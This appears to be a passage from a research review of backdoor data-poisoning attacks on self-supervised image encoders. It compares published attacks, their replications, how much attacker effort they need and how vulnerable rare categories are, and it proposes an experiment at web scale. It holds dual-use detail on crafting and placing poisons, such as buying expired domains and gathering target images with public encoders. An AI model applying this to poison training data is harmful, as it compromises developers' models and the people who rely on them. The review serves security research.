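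Backdoors are also hard to notice in use, because a triggered error looks like an ordinary mistake. The lack of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that no one has tried such an attack, and somewhat better evidence that no one has caused large, visible damage with one.

The argument from incentives does not apply to protesters, who need neither a particular victim nor a quick result because they count any damage to the model as success. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them, so that an image generator trained on them learns to link words with the wrong content. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists with similar aims for chatbots.

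It is doubtful that tools such as Nightshade, which artists use to alter their pictures, threaten image-only encoders. Nightshade works by creating a mismatch between a picture and its caption, and these encoders never use captions. No one seems to have measured its effect on them, or on a commercial image generator. Altering pictures of many different subjects also does not teach an encoder to link one trigger to one category. In tests by Saha and colleagues, a trigger scattered over all categories did little damage. Raff and colleagues conclude that poisoning is often ineffective even in tests that favour the attacker. They base this on a 2022 evaluation of a related kind of tool, which alters personal photographs to defeat face recognition.

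### Small collections with a known purpose

An intermediate position is that the main danger lies in specialised encoders, such as those for faces, medical images or satellite pictures. Their training collections are often small, so an attacker needs few images to poison a given fraction, and the attacker can guess what users will classify. In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tampered with a face encoder while assuming that the attacker knew nothing about the victim's task. They tested classifiers for age, race and emotion, which are fairly obvious uses of such an encoder.

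The prices that Carlini and colleagues collected support this view for faces. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

| Collection | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Images that share represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 610 |
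| VGG Face (faces) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |

FaceScrub is the only one of these collections in which $1,000 was certain to buy more than 0.5% of the images, the fraction poisoned in the Rottweiler experiment. Its creators published hashes of the images, but almost none of the download programs written by others check them. With the same budget, an attacker can buy a larger fraction of a small collection but far more images in a large one. Small collections are therefore more exposed only if an attack's success depends on the fraction of poisoned images rather than their number.

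The argument is weaker for medical and satellite images, because outsiders usually cannot add pictures to a hospital's or satellite operator's archive. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of respondents said that their training data was not accessible to outsiders. A hospital is more likely to get a backdoor by fine-tuning a general encoder that someone has tampered with. Jin and colleagues tested this with microscope images of tissue. After the victim fine-tuned a ResNet-50 encoder on images from three hospitals, the trigger changed the result from tumour to "no tumor" for 72% of the tumour images from another hospital. An earlier attack reached 63% on the same test. These results are a good reason for hospitals to check where their encoders come from, but they involve no poisoned training collection.

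Experiments cannot show what future attackers will want. They can help with the questions of fact on which the two cases disagree:

- Do the published attacks work in other researchers' hands, and do their success rates measure what an attacker needs?
- Does the attacker have to collect images of the target category?
- Does an attack on a larger collection need the same number of poisons or the same fraction?
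- Does the removal of near-duplicate images also remove poisons?
- When a developer uses trusted seed images to select similar ones from the web, do poisons become rarer or more common?
- Does drawing evenly from clusters of similar images dilute poisons or multiply them?
- Can a developer afford to search a billion images for poisons?

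## What the laboratory experiments measure and how well they replicate

Most published success rates come from the people who designed the attack. They choose the image collection, the target category, the training settings and when to measure, and any of these choices can change the success rate by tens of percentage points. Other groups have since re-run several attacks. They agree that poisoned images can plant a backdoor in a small encoder, but they often disagree about how well a particular attack works.

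### Six attacks under the same conditions

Dai, Gao and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*. They ran six attacks that poison only images, including the patch attack by Saha and colleagues, which later papers call SSL-Backdoor. Two others, CorruptEncoder by Zhang and colleagues and the later Noisy Alignment by Chen and colleagues, used composite images. PoisonedEncoder also combines images, but it aims to make a classifier misread a few chosen images rather than every image with a trigger.

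The remaining two attacks hide their triggers. CTRL, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, adds a faint repeating pattern across the whole image. BLTO trains a separate network to add a faint change that differs from image to image.

Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2, BYOL, SimCLR and SimSiam. They poisoned 1% of the images, chose "truck" as the target category, and trained for 600 passes through the data. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would label about 10% of triggered images as trucks. They then repeated the test on ImageNet-100, where chance is about 1%, with the four attacks that had shown some effect.

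The table compares their results with those of Chen and colleagues, who used the same four training methods, and Li and colleagues, who used all but MoCo v2. Each range runs from the lowest success rate among the training methods to the highest.

| Attack and collection | Dai and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | about 13% to 39% | 40.1% to 69.2% | 33.2% to 53.1% |
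| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | near chance | 33.9% to 70.2% | 5.5% to 10.2% |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | about 10% to 97.9% | 11.2% to 22.0% | 61.9% to 85.3% |
| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | near chance | 0.1% to 4.7% | 20.4% to 39.2% |
| PoisonedEncoder, CIFAR-10 | chance | not tested | 10.7% to 11.1% |
| CorruptEncoder, CIFAR-10 | about 10% | not tested | not tested |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet-100 | not tested | 20.4% to 55.1% | not tested |
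| BLTO, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% to 92.8% | 98.7% to 99.4% | not tested |
| BLTO, ImageNet-100 | roughly 80% | 31.6% to 77.6% | not tested |
| Noisy Alignment, CIFAR-10 | above 88% | 72.6% to 85.6% | not tested |
| Noisy Alignment, ImageNet-100 | about 85% to nearly 100% | 64.8% to 97.1% | not tested |

Noisy Alignment replicates best, with a success rate above 60% in every test. Both groups that tried PoisonedEncoder got chance-level results, but the attack was never meant to work on arbitrary images, so this is hardly a failed replication. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of both PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder to the many clean images of trucks already in the collection, which interfere with the link between trigger and category.

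Results for the other attacks vary much more between research groups. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CTRL succeeded 97.9% of the time for Dai and colleagues, 85.3% for Li and colleagues and 22.0% for Chen and colleagues. SSL-Backdoor almost completely failed on ImageNet-100 for one group and succeeded 70% of the time for another.

The success rate near 100% that Dai and colleagues report for Noisy Alignment is hard to reconcile with their classifier results. They measured success on the encoders themselves, and separately fitted classifiers to those encoders using the labeled fifth of the data. For the classifiers, they calculated how often two triggered images received the same label and subtracted how often two clean images did. This difference would be close to 1 if a trigger sent nearly every ImageNet-100 picture to one class, but for Noisy Alignment it was never above 0.01. They suggest that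 labels fail to capture some of the clustering in the embeddings, but that does not explain how such a high success rate could leave the labels almost unchanged. Either the backdoor largely failed to reach the classifiers or one set of figures is wrong. Chen and colleagues measured success with a linear probe and found high rates, which makes an error in the figures more plausible.

### Why the same attack gets different scores

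Much of the disagreement about CTRL comes from whether the encoders were trained with blur. Chen and colleagues blurred half of the crops during training, a common step in contrastive learning that can wash out a faint pattern. When they left out the blur, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 11–22% to 40–81%. Li and colleagues had trained without blur, so their higher figures are a poor guide to encoders trained with it.

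Li and colleagues also made the trigger twice as strong in the test images as in the poisons. This is legitimate, because an attacker controls the images shown to the finished classifier, but it affects the reported success rate. In one series with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, raising the strength of the test trigger from 50 to 250 on their scale increased the success rate from 36% to 99%. They cite the 99% in their abstract, but the rates in their main comparison, which used a strength of 100, were 62% to 85%.

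Li and colleagues shrank ImageNet-100 images to 64 by 64 pixels, about a twelfth the area of the usual 224 by 224, and CTRL succeeded between 20% and 39% of the time. Dai and colleagues kept the larger size and the attack failed, which they attribute to the pattern being spread too thinly over so many pixels. *GhostEncoder* (2023) also casts doubt on faint triggers. It adapted two attacks from supervised learning to self-supervised encoders and found that the poisoning versions rarely succeeded, probably because no label tied the trigger to a category and there was no obvious patch for the encoder to detect.

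Patch size probably explains much of the failure of SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100. Dai and colleagues kept the patch the same size in pixels on both collections. An 8-by-8 patch, the size that Chen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, covers about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.13% of a 224-by-224 image. Saha and colleagues had used a 50-by-50 patch, which covers about 5%. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence about the original attack, and Dai and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they suggest scaling the patch to the image. The patch's position also matters. When Li and colleagues always put it in the lower right corner, where random crops often miss it, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to chance.

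The quality of the encoders also varied. On ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues' clean encoders reached 32% to 51% accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' runs with SSL-Backdoor, accuracy on clean images was 67% to 80%. If an encoder groups dogs poorly, a trigger has no clear "dog" region to move a picture into, so weak encoders may make attacks look less effective than they are. The experiments differed in too many other ways for their results to prove this.

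#### How many images did they poison?

Some of the difference on CIFAR-10 seems to come from an arithmetic error. Chen and colleagues say they added about 2,500 poisoned images and call this 0.5%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 2,500 is 5%, and 0.5% would be 250.

The count is more likely to be right than the percentage. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so 2,500 poisons would be half of a class, as the 650 poisons used on ImageNet-100 are. Success on CIFAR-10 also levelled off at around 1,000 reference images, the pictures of the target category used to make the poisons. Each poison contains one reference image, so the 250 poisons implied by the percentage could not have used 1,000 of them.

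If this reading is correct, Chen and colleagues used five times as many poisons on CIFAR-10 as the other two groups, which would help explain why SSL-Backdoor scored higher in their experiments. A reader who trusted the percentage would also overestimate the attacks' efficiency by a factor of ten.

Errors like this are fairly common. In a test on captioned images, the same paper gives 250 out of 50,000 as 0.05%, when it is 0.5%. Li and colleagues give 100 out of 50,000 as 0.5%, when it is 0.2%. These errors don't change whether an attack worked, but they would distort any estimate that applies the stated fraction to a collection of a billion images.

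#### Differences that nobody has explained

The results for the original patch attack are the most puzzling to compare. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues found an average success rate of 9.3%, while Chen and colleagues found 50.9%. Both groups used about 650 poisons, a 50-by-50 patch and a ResNet-18. The choice of target alone does not explain the gap, because even the best of the ten targets in the original experiment reached only 29.9%.

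Chen and colleagues trained for 300 passes instead of 200. They also rescaled every embedding to length one before fitting the probe, so the probe used only the embedding's direction. If a trigger changes an embedding's length as well as its direction, rescaling could strengthen or weaken the measured attack. Neither group tested each change separately.

The measured success rate can also depend heavily on when in training it is measured. In three runs of CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100 by Chen and colleagues, the success rate rose to between 60% and 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes, then often declined. Their comparison uses the end of training, where CorruptEncoder scored 55% with MoCo v2 and 20% with BYOL. A paper that reported the best intermediate version would make the same attack look much stronger. Developers usually release an encoder after training ends, so the final figure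 is more useful. CTRL, by contrast, generally remained effective when Li and colleagues trained for 600 to 1,000 passes on CIFAR-10.

### Triggers that work without any poison

A success rate is evidence of a backdoor only if the same trigger has much less effect on an encoder trained on clean data. Saha and colleagues made this comparison for every target. Li and colleagues made it for CTRL and found that clean encoders assigned 10% to 12% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target class, which is about what chance predicts.

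BLTO succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 in tests by Chen and colleagues, but its trigger also worked 80 to 90% of the time on unpoisoned encoders. The network that generates the trigger had learned to make almost any picture resemble the target category. BLTO's triggers are therefore close to adversarial examples, which work without poisoned training data.

Chen and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the success rate on clean encoders. The table shows their corrected figures and the clean-encoder rates inferred from the subtraction.

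| Collection and training method | BLTO, poisoned encoder | BLTO, clean encoder (calculated) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 86.0% | 13.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 99.4% | 90.3% | 9.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, SimSiam | 99.1% | 81.4% | 17.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 98.7% | 83.1% | 15.6 points |
| ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 11.1% | 34.0 points |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 77.6% | 30.5% | 47.1 points |
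| ImageNet-100, SimSiam | 31.6% | 8.5% | 23.1 points |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 51.0% | 17.2% | 33.8 points |

With MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, poisoning added only 13.1 percentage points because the trigger already fooled the clean encoder on 86% of the images, leaving at most 14 points to gain. This makes CIFAR-10 a poor dataset for testing the attack. The poisons clearly contributed on ImageNet-100, where the trigger alone was much weaker.

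Dai and colleagues give no such baseline for BLTO's success rate, so it is unclear how much of the 91 to 93% on CIFAR-10 came from poisoning. They compared the embeddings of triggered images between poisoned and clean encoders, but they had trained the clean encoders on other collections, when the right comparison was a clean encoder trained on CIFAR-10.

### Differences between targets and between runs

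The attack is less predictable than its average success rate suggests. In the original experiment with BYOL, false positives ranged from 289 to 3,682 depending on the target. The average success rate was 29%, but the median was about 20%, because a few very successful attacks raised the average. With a better probe, trained on 10% of the labels, false positives still ranged from 429 to 4,274.

A target category that is easy to attack with one training method can be hard to attack with another. "Tabby cat" was the best target for MoCo v2, with 1,480 false positives, but produced only 35 with MSF. "Ambulance" was nearly the worst for MoCo v2, with 103, and the best for MSF, with 2,520. An attacker could test targets on their own model, pick the most promising one, and still fail because the developer used a different training method. Saha and colleagues also gave each target its own trigger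 patch, so their results can't be used to tell whether the category or the patch made some targets easier to attack than others.

Some of this variation may be due to chance. Training starts from random weights and processes images in a random order, so two encoders trained on identical data will differ somewhat. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, averaged their results over five random seeds for each of the same ten targets. But they describe the seeds as part of fitting the probe, which would not capture differences between encoders. Two members of that team had also worked on the original attack, so this is not an independent replication.

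Such differences can be large in language models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports results from three random seeds for each model size. In one test of its largest model (4 billion parameters), the attack succeeded 16.2% of the time on average, but single runs ranged from 3.9% to 26.0%. The clean model of the same size scored 0.0%. If image encoders vary as much, many of the gaps between attacks in the comparison tables mean very little.

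Testing an attack with only a few random seeds does not systematically bias the results for or against it. But the published record will favour the attack if researchers are more likely to write up runs that worked. This is somewhat less of a concern with Dai and colleagues, who had no stake in any of the six attacks.

### How the tests differ from web-scale training

The categories of ImageNet-100 are about equal in size, and most of its images have one large object in view. Both properties probably make the patch attack look more effective than it would be on web images. If the target category is dogs, a random crop that contains the trigger will usually contain part of the dog too, and the clean dog photographs form a large, distinct group with which the model can associate the trigger. Web images are often cluttered, and some categories are thousands of times more common than others.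 However, an attacker can choose uncluttered photographs for the poisons, and a rare category has fewer clean images to counteract them. For rare categories, experiments on balanced collections might therefore understate the danger.

Researchers usually test ResNet-18, which is far smaller than the transformers that large developers train. It is unclear whether larger networks are more or less vulnerable. They can learn more rare patterns, including a trigger, but they can also learn to tell the trigger apart from the object. Li and colleagues tried CTRL on four small networks and concluded that the choice of encoder hardly mattered, although the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 38% for ShuffleNet-V2 to 85% for ResNet-18.

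In the standard test, the probe sorts pictures into the same categories that appeared in the encoder's training data. This makes the attack look more effective than it would be in practice, because users of a general-purpose encoder choose their own categories. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) treats matching categories as a requirement of poisoning attacks and tests these attacks using the same image collection for the encoder and the probe.

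Chen and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet-100 and tested the Noisy Alignment attack on other collections. Its success rate fell as the test data became less like the training data (see table).

| Data for the probe and the reference images | MoCo v2 | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 84.8% | 97.1% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 77.1% | 84.3% |
| STL-10 | 59.0% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 49.8% |

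The attack weakened considerably but still worked on at least four in ten pictures. This test assumes the attacker knew which collection the victim would use. Li and colleagues considered an easier goal, simply making the classifier fail. They trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and fitted a classifier for CIFAR-10. It recognised 55.7% of clean pictures but only 20.5% of triggered ones. When the user's categories did not include the attacker's target, "truck", the classifier tended to put triggered pictures in similar categories, such as "bus" or "train".

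A probe is also an easy test for an attack to pass, because it measures only whether an embedding has crossed the boundary into another class, not how far it has moved. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) applied a stricter test to two poisoning attacks on CLIP encoders. Triggered pictures had to get nearly the same embedding as one target picture, so that a language model attached to the encoder would describe the target picture instead. Across 4,000 test pictures, the triggers moved the embeddings only slightly towards the target. Results from probes therefore overstate the danger to programs that depend on the exact content of an embedding.

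A probe trained on very few labels can miss a backdoor. The patch attack worked better with 10% of the labels than with 1%, and CTRL became more successful and more consistent as Li and colleagues added labeled examples.

Finally, researchers add the trigger to a file and give that file directly to the encoder, whereas pictures on the web are often resized and compressed first, both before training and before use. These steps should have little effect on a large coloured patch but more on a faint pattern, so tests that omit them overstate the success of hidden triggers most. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the training images, CTRL still worked at moderate levels, but stronger noise cut its success rate to 16% and lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points.

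### Transformers and larger collections

There is some evidence that poisoning works on transformers. Tejankar and colleagues used MoCo-v3 to train ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, on ImageNet-100 with the original patch poisons added. Their defence, which looks for patches that act as triggers in the poisoned encoder, found about 99% of the poisons. On a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2, the attack was too weak for the defence to detect. The transformer had evidently learned the trigger well, though the two tests differed in training method as well as network.

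Only one published test of image-only poisoning on DINO seems to exist, and it shows that DINO's training method gives no immunity. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) poisoned ImageNet-100 with two versions of the attack. The success rates were 21% and 55% on DINO, and 37% and 70% on MoCo-v3.

However, these results are weak evidence about DINOv2, because the DINO encoders classified only 43 to 44% of clean pictures correctly. The attacker also did not choose a target category. Wang and colleagues counted success for whichever class received the most triggered pictures. That measure suits an attacker who wants to cause errors of any kind, but not one who needs a particular product to be classified as something else.

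Chen and colleagues attacked a transformer version of CLIP trained from scratch on 50,000 captioned images, with a success rate of 93.1%. But the model classified only 16.2% of clean images correctly, and the attack used captions. No published test on image-only training appears to have used a dataset larger than ImageNet-1k, and Saha and colleagues ran only two attacks on that dataset, one aimed at Rottweilers and one at cats in general.

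A decisive experiment would train the same transformer, with a DINO-style method, on web collections of about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million images. Researchers would add the poisoned images to their own copy of each collection, so that nothing harmful reached the web, and would do so before filtering, so that the filters had a chance to remove them. They would fix at least ten targets and triggers in advance, train each encoder from several random seeds, and train clean encoders on the same images without the poisons for comparison. One series of runs would keep the number of poisoned images constant as the collection grew, and another would keep their fraction of the collection constant. The probes would include categories that the attacker had not anticipated, and the researchers would measure the attack's success only at the end of training.

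A small version would be feasible. Saha and colleagues needed about 12 hours on two consumer graphics cards to train a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 for 200 passes over ImageNet-100, or about 26 million images in total. At that speed, one pass over 142 million images, the size of DINOv2's collection, would take roughly 130 card-hours. Training 33 encoders this way, with three seeds for each of ten targets plus three clean encoders, would take about 4,300 card-hours. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports using 3,712 hours on much faster cards to evaluate eight attacks on captioned images, so academic groups already work on this scale.

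Transformers would cost many times more, especially with ten crops per image, and downloading and storing the images would add to the cost. The ResNet version would show whether 650 poisons still have any effect among 142 million images, which no laboratory result so far can establish, though it would not reveal how DINOv2 itself behaves.

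## Whether the attacker needs images of the target category

Without labels, only the content of the pictures can tie a trigger to a category. To get triggered pictures into the Rottweiler region of the embedding space, something in the poisons has to look like a Rottweiler. In models that learn from captions, the captions can link the trigger to the category instead. Chen and colleagues attacked CLIP by pairing triggered pictures of other things with sentences describing the target category, and their success rate was 100%.

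The poisoned images also have to come mostly from one category. Wang and colleagues added a trigger to several groups of ImageNet-100 images and trained a separate encoder with SimCLR for each group. When 99.7% of a group belonged to one category, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. When the most common category made up only 39% or 44% of a group, the success rates were 2% and 3%, barely above the 1% for randomly chosen images. The attack needed less uniformity on CIFAR-10, where a group with 65% of its images from one category had a 59% success rate.

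To meet this need, Saha and colleagues patched half the pictures of one category in ImageNet-100 and all of them in ImageNet-1k. Patching the whole category in ImageNet-100 raised the average number of false positives with MoCo v2 from 461 to 1,683, a success rate of about 34%. Patching only about 65 pictures, or 5% of the category, had almost no effect. Their attack on cats in general needed only a tenth of each cat category.

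Each patched Rottweiler in these experiments was a picture the attacker had, a picture already in the curator's collection, and one fewer clean Rottweiler. On the web, anyone can save photographs of Rottweilers, but few people can edit the copies a developer will train on, and controlling half of all the Rottweilers in a web collection is harder still. The literature tends not to separate these requirements. Wang and colleagues object that earlier attacks poison many pictures of the target category, for example half of them, and that these are hard to get for someone without labels. Zhang and colleagues object to the manual effort of collecting several hundred pictures. At ten seconds a picture, though, a person could pick out 650 Rottweilers in under two hours, while an attacker might be unable to control half of a common category however much they spent.

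### From hundreds of pictures to three

CTRL, the attack with a faint pattern, did little to reduce the number of target-category pictures the attacker uses. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has a small set of these pictures, but they poisoned 1% of each collection. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 pictures, a tenth of the category. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 it is about as many as the whole category contains. Their results suggest that the attacker doesn't need to choose the pictures carefully. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 85% for randomly chosen pictures, 57% for the most typical pictures and 31% for a deliberately varied selection. On CIFAR-100, no selection method was consistently best.

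Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) reduced the requirement to 50 reference images in *PoisonedEncoder*. They took these from the dataset on which they later tested the classifier, so the attacker needed no access to the encoder's collection. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, they got a single chosen picture misclassified in 80% of trials when the classifier sorted everyday objects and animals, 90% when it checked faces for masks, and 50% when it sorted satellite images, though they ran only ten trials for each. On the full ImageNet collection, the attack worked against the mask classifier in 70% of trials.

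CorruptEncoder requires three reference images. Zhang and colleagues spread the cut-outs from these images over 650 poisoned images, so each cut-out appeared about 217 times. In the same test, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL each used 650 pictures of the target category and succeeded 14% and 21% of the time, compared with 90% for CorruptEncoder. The design of the poison evidently mattered far more than the number of different pictures used to make it.

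More pictures of the target category still help, because three may represent it poorly. If the victim's classifier would not recognise the reference images, linking the trigger to them achieves little. In a test on pet breeds that kept the total number of poisons fixed, an attack with three reference images succeeded 72% of the time. Adding one picture of the breed raised this to 80%, adding five raised it to 94%, and adding ten raised it to 98%.

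Noisy Alignment, the later composite attack, went back to using more images. Chen and colleagues used as many reference images as poisons, about 650 on ImageNet-100, plus an equal number of pictures of other things. When they varied these numbers on CIFAR-10, the success rate levelled off at about 1,000 reference images and 200 others. An attacker willing to accept a lower success rate could collect fewer.

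*ESTAS* (Xue and Lou, 2022) appears to need even fewer images of the target category than CorruptEncoder, since its title refers to "one target unlabelled sample". But Zhang and colleagues class it among the attacks that alter an encoder's weights directly, so it doesn't show what an attacker who can only publish images would need.

The table gives the requirement and the result for each poisoning attack, as measured by the people who designed it.

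| Attack and collection | Pictures of the target category the attacker used | Number of poisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | about 650, half the category | about 650 | 9% to 29% on average, depending on the training method |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-1k | about 1,300, the whole category | about 1,300 | about 2% |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 500, a tenth of the category | 500 | 62% to 85% |
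| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | about 1,300, roughly the whole category | about 1,300 | 20% to 39% |
| PoisonedEncoder, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 500 | 50% to 90%, for single chosen pictures |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet-100 | 3 | 650 | 72% to 96% |
| Noisy Alignment, ImageNet-100 | about 650 | about 650 | 65% to 97% |
| No-label attack, ImageNet-100 | the whole collection, without labels | about 700 | 50% to 74%, with no choice of target |

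### An attacker with the whole collection but no labels

Wang and colleagues (last row of the table) asked whether an attacker could do without any labels. They imagine someone who runs an unofficial download site for a public dataset and has every image, but did not build the dataset and may not understand it. One of their examples is CEM500K, a set of 500,000 electron microscope images of cells, which few outsiders could sort by hand.

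The attacker uses an existing encoder to find a group of pictures that resemble each other, adds the trigger to that group, and publishes the altered dataset. Finding the group this way took about ten seconds on one consumer graphics card. Ordinary clustering was unreliable, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes produced groups in which only about a fifth of the pictures shared a category. A second method selected pictures that were close to each other and far from everything else. On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the pictures in the resulting group belonged to one category.

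The second method succeeded 50% to 74% of the time across four training methods, compared with 12% to 40% for clustering and 1% to 7% for pictures chosen at random. Some of the gap between the two methods comes from the categories they happened to find. With SimCLR, the clustering attack succeeded 40% of the time, and the rate rose to 54% when Wang and colleagues used the true labels to poison only pictures from that category. For the category found by the second method, the rate was 75% with true labels and 74% without, so an attacker who has the images loses very little by not having the labels.

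This attack removes one requirement but keeps the two that are hardest to meet on the web. The attacker must have the victim's entire collection and alter about 60% of one category in it (0.6% of the images in ImageNet-100, or 6% in CIFAR-10). A team that crawls the web itself does not download its images from a middleman who could alter them this way. Some collections also now come with published hashes, which would reveal the altered files to anyone who checked them.

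The assumption that this attacker cannot choose the target is reasonable for microscope images. It is too strict for everyday photographs, because an attacker could look at a few pictures in the group and see whether they showed dogs or boats. More importantly for web collections, an attacker can use a public encoder to gather hundreds of pictures of one kind from an unsorted set with almost no errors, so even the two hours of sorting may be unnecessary. However, ImageNet-100 is easy to sort because people had already selected its pictures to fit a hundred categories.

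### Competition from clean pictures

An attacker with three reference images must still overcome the clean images of the target category in the collection. The main evidence that these images can defeat an attack comes from *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, where PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed against the 5,000 clean truck images in CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues argue that both attacks assume the encoder's training data contains no images of the target category, so the encoder can associate that category with the trigger alone.

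If they are right, web collections have a natural defence, because any common category will have far more clean pictures than poisoned ones. But they did not repeat the test without the trucks, and several other results are hard to reconcile with their explanation.

Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptEncoder with and without clean pictures of the target category in the encoder's collection. The attack succeeded 96% of the time when the target was the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, which had about 1,300 clean pictures in the collection, and 90% of the time when it was the African hunting dog, which had none. A version of PoisonedEncoder that used a trigger also did better when clean pictures were present, at 77% compared with 53%. Only SSL-Backdoor did worse with them, at 6% compared with 14%. Some of these differences may be due to the choice of dog, since only one kind was tested in each situation,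 but clean pictures clearly did not block the two attacks that Dai and colleagues say they block. Chen and colleagues also got CorruptEncoder to work on a category that was present, though less well.

The results of Liu and colleagues also conflict with the explanation. They trained the encoder on CIFAR-10 and tested it on STL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals. Of the ten classes in STL-10, only monkeys are missing from CIFAR-10. If clean pictures protected a category, monkeys should have been the easiest target. Instead, attacks aimed at monkeys succeeded in 56% of trials, while those aimed at most of the other classes always succeeded. Only dogs were a harder target, at 11%. Liu and colleagues attribute both low figures to the classifier, which recognised only about half of the clean dogs and monkeys, compared with 72% of pictures overall. The evidence is only suggestive, because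 each figure rests on nine trials and the attack concerned single pictures rather than a trigger.

Finally, in Dai and colleagues' own tests, Noisy Alignment overcame the same 5,000 trucks, although it also relies on composite images.

CorruptEncoder may have failed on CIFAR-10 for other reasons. The images are only 32 pixels wide, which leaves little room for a recognisable object, a background and a trigger, and Dai and colleagues did not try the attack on larger images. The ratio of clean images to poisons may also matter. Dai and colleagues' test had about ten clean trucks for each poison, while the test by Zhang and colleagues had only two clean mountain dogs for each poison. Clean images might weaken the attack because contrastive training pushes different images apart, so each clean truck pushes slightly against the trigger. That could explain only part of the failure, because CorruptEncoder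 also failed with BYOL and SimSiam, which do not push images apart.

Ratios of clean pictures to poisons would be far higher in web collections than any of these. CTRL, which patches pictures of the category, still worked about half the time on CIFAR-10 with between 20 and 50 clean pictures for each poison (depending on which of Li and colleagues' two conflicting figures is right). If a collection held a million clean dog pictures and 650 poisons, there would be about 1,500 clean pictures for each poison. The published results don't show whether an attack would work at that ratio.

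### Common and rare categories

Rare categories, such as an unusual breed, a small brand or a private person, may be more vulnerable than common ones, because an attacker needs fewer images to outnumber the real ones. Suppose that one image in a hundred in DINOv2's collection of 142 million shows a dog. An attacker who wanted to poison half of those 1.42 million pictures would need 710,000. If one image in a million shows a particular breed, there would be 142 pictures of it, and 650 poisons would outnumber them by more than four to one. These frequencies are invented, but a range this wide is plausible for web images.

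Zhang and colleagues provide the best experimental support. Most of their targets were missing from the collection used to train the encoder. Success rates for four such categories from ImageNet ranged from 84% for ski masks to 99% for the komondor, a sheepdog with a corded coat. When they trained encoders on SUN397, a collection of scenes rather than objects, the attack on the African hunting dog still succeeded at least 93% of the time. This suggests that the attack can work on an unfamiliar breed even if the encoder hasn't learned about dogs from other breeds.

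Other results suggest that rarity can protect a category. An encoder that has learned little about a category may scatter its pictures, leaving no single region for the attacker to link the trigger to. Monkeys were a hard target for Liu and colleagues, and satellite images, which look nothing like the pictures in CIFAR-10, were harder to attack than masks or everyday objects. The falling success rates in Chen and colleagues' transfer tests also suggest that rarity helps.

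The clearest case of protection comes from captioned images. Zhang and colleagues added 500 poisons to 500,000 captioned pictures and trained CLIP models on the result. They first used the attack by Carlini and Terzis, which puts the trigger on unrelated pictures and names the target category in the caption. They then replaced half of the poisons with pictures of the target category, also captioned with its name.

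| Target category | Captions only | Captions and pictures of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 94% | 98% |
| Ski mask | 96% | 97% |
| Rottweiler | 0% | 57% |
| Komondor | 0% | 61% |
| Lorikeet | 0.1% | 89% |

The collection held few captioned pictures of Rottweilers, komondors and lorikeets (a kind of parrot). According to Zhang and colleagues, the model had therefore not learned what these names referred to, so linking the trigger to the name had no effect on how a classifier sorted the pictures. Supplying pictures of these categories removed most of this protection. An attacker has to supply pictures to poison an image-only encoder, so the last column is the better guide to attacks on such encoders. In that column, the rare categories were still somewhat harder to attack than the common ones.

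A rare category seems likely to be vulnerable if the encoder can already tell it apart from similar things, as a good encoder can with most dog breeds. The conclusion that common categories are safe depends on clean pictures competing with the poisoned ones, and the evidence for such competition is weak.

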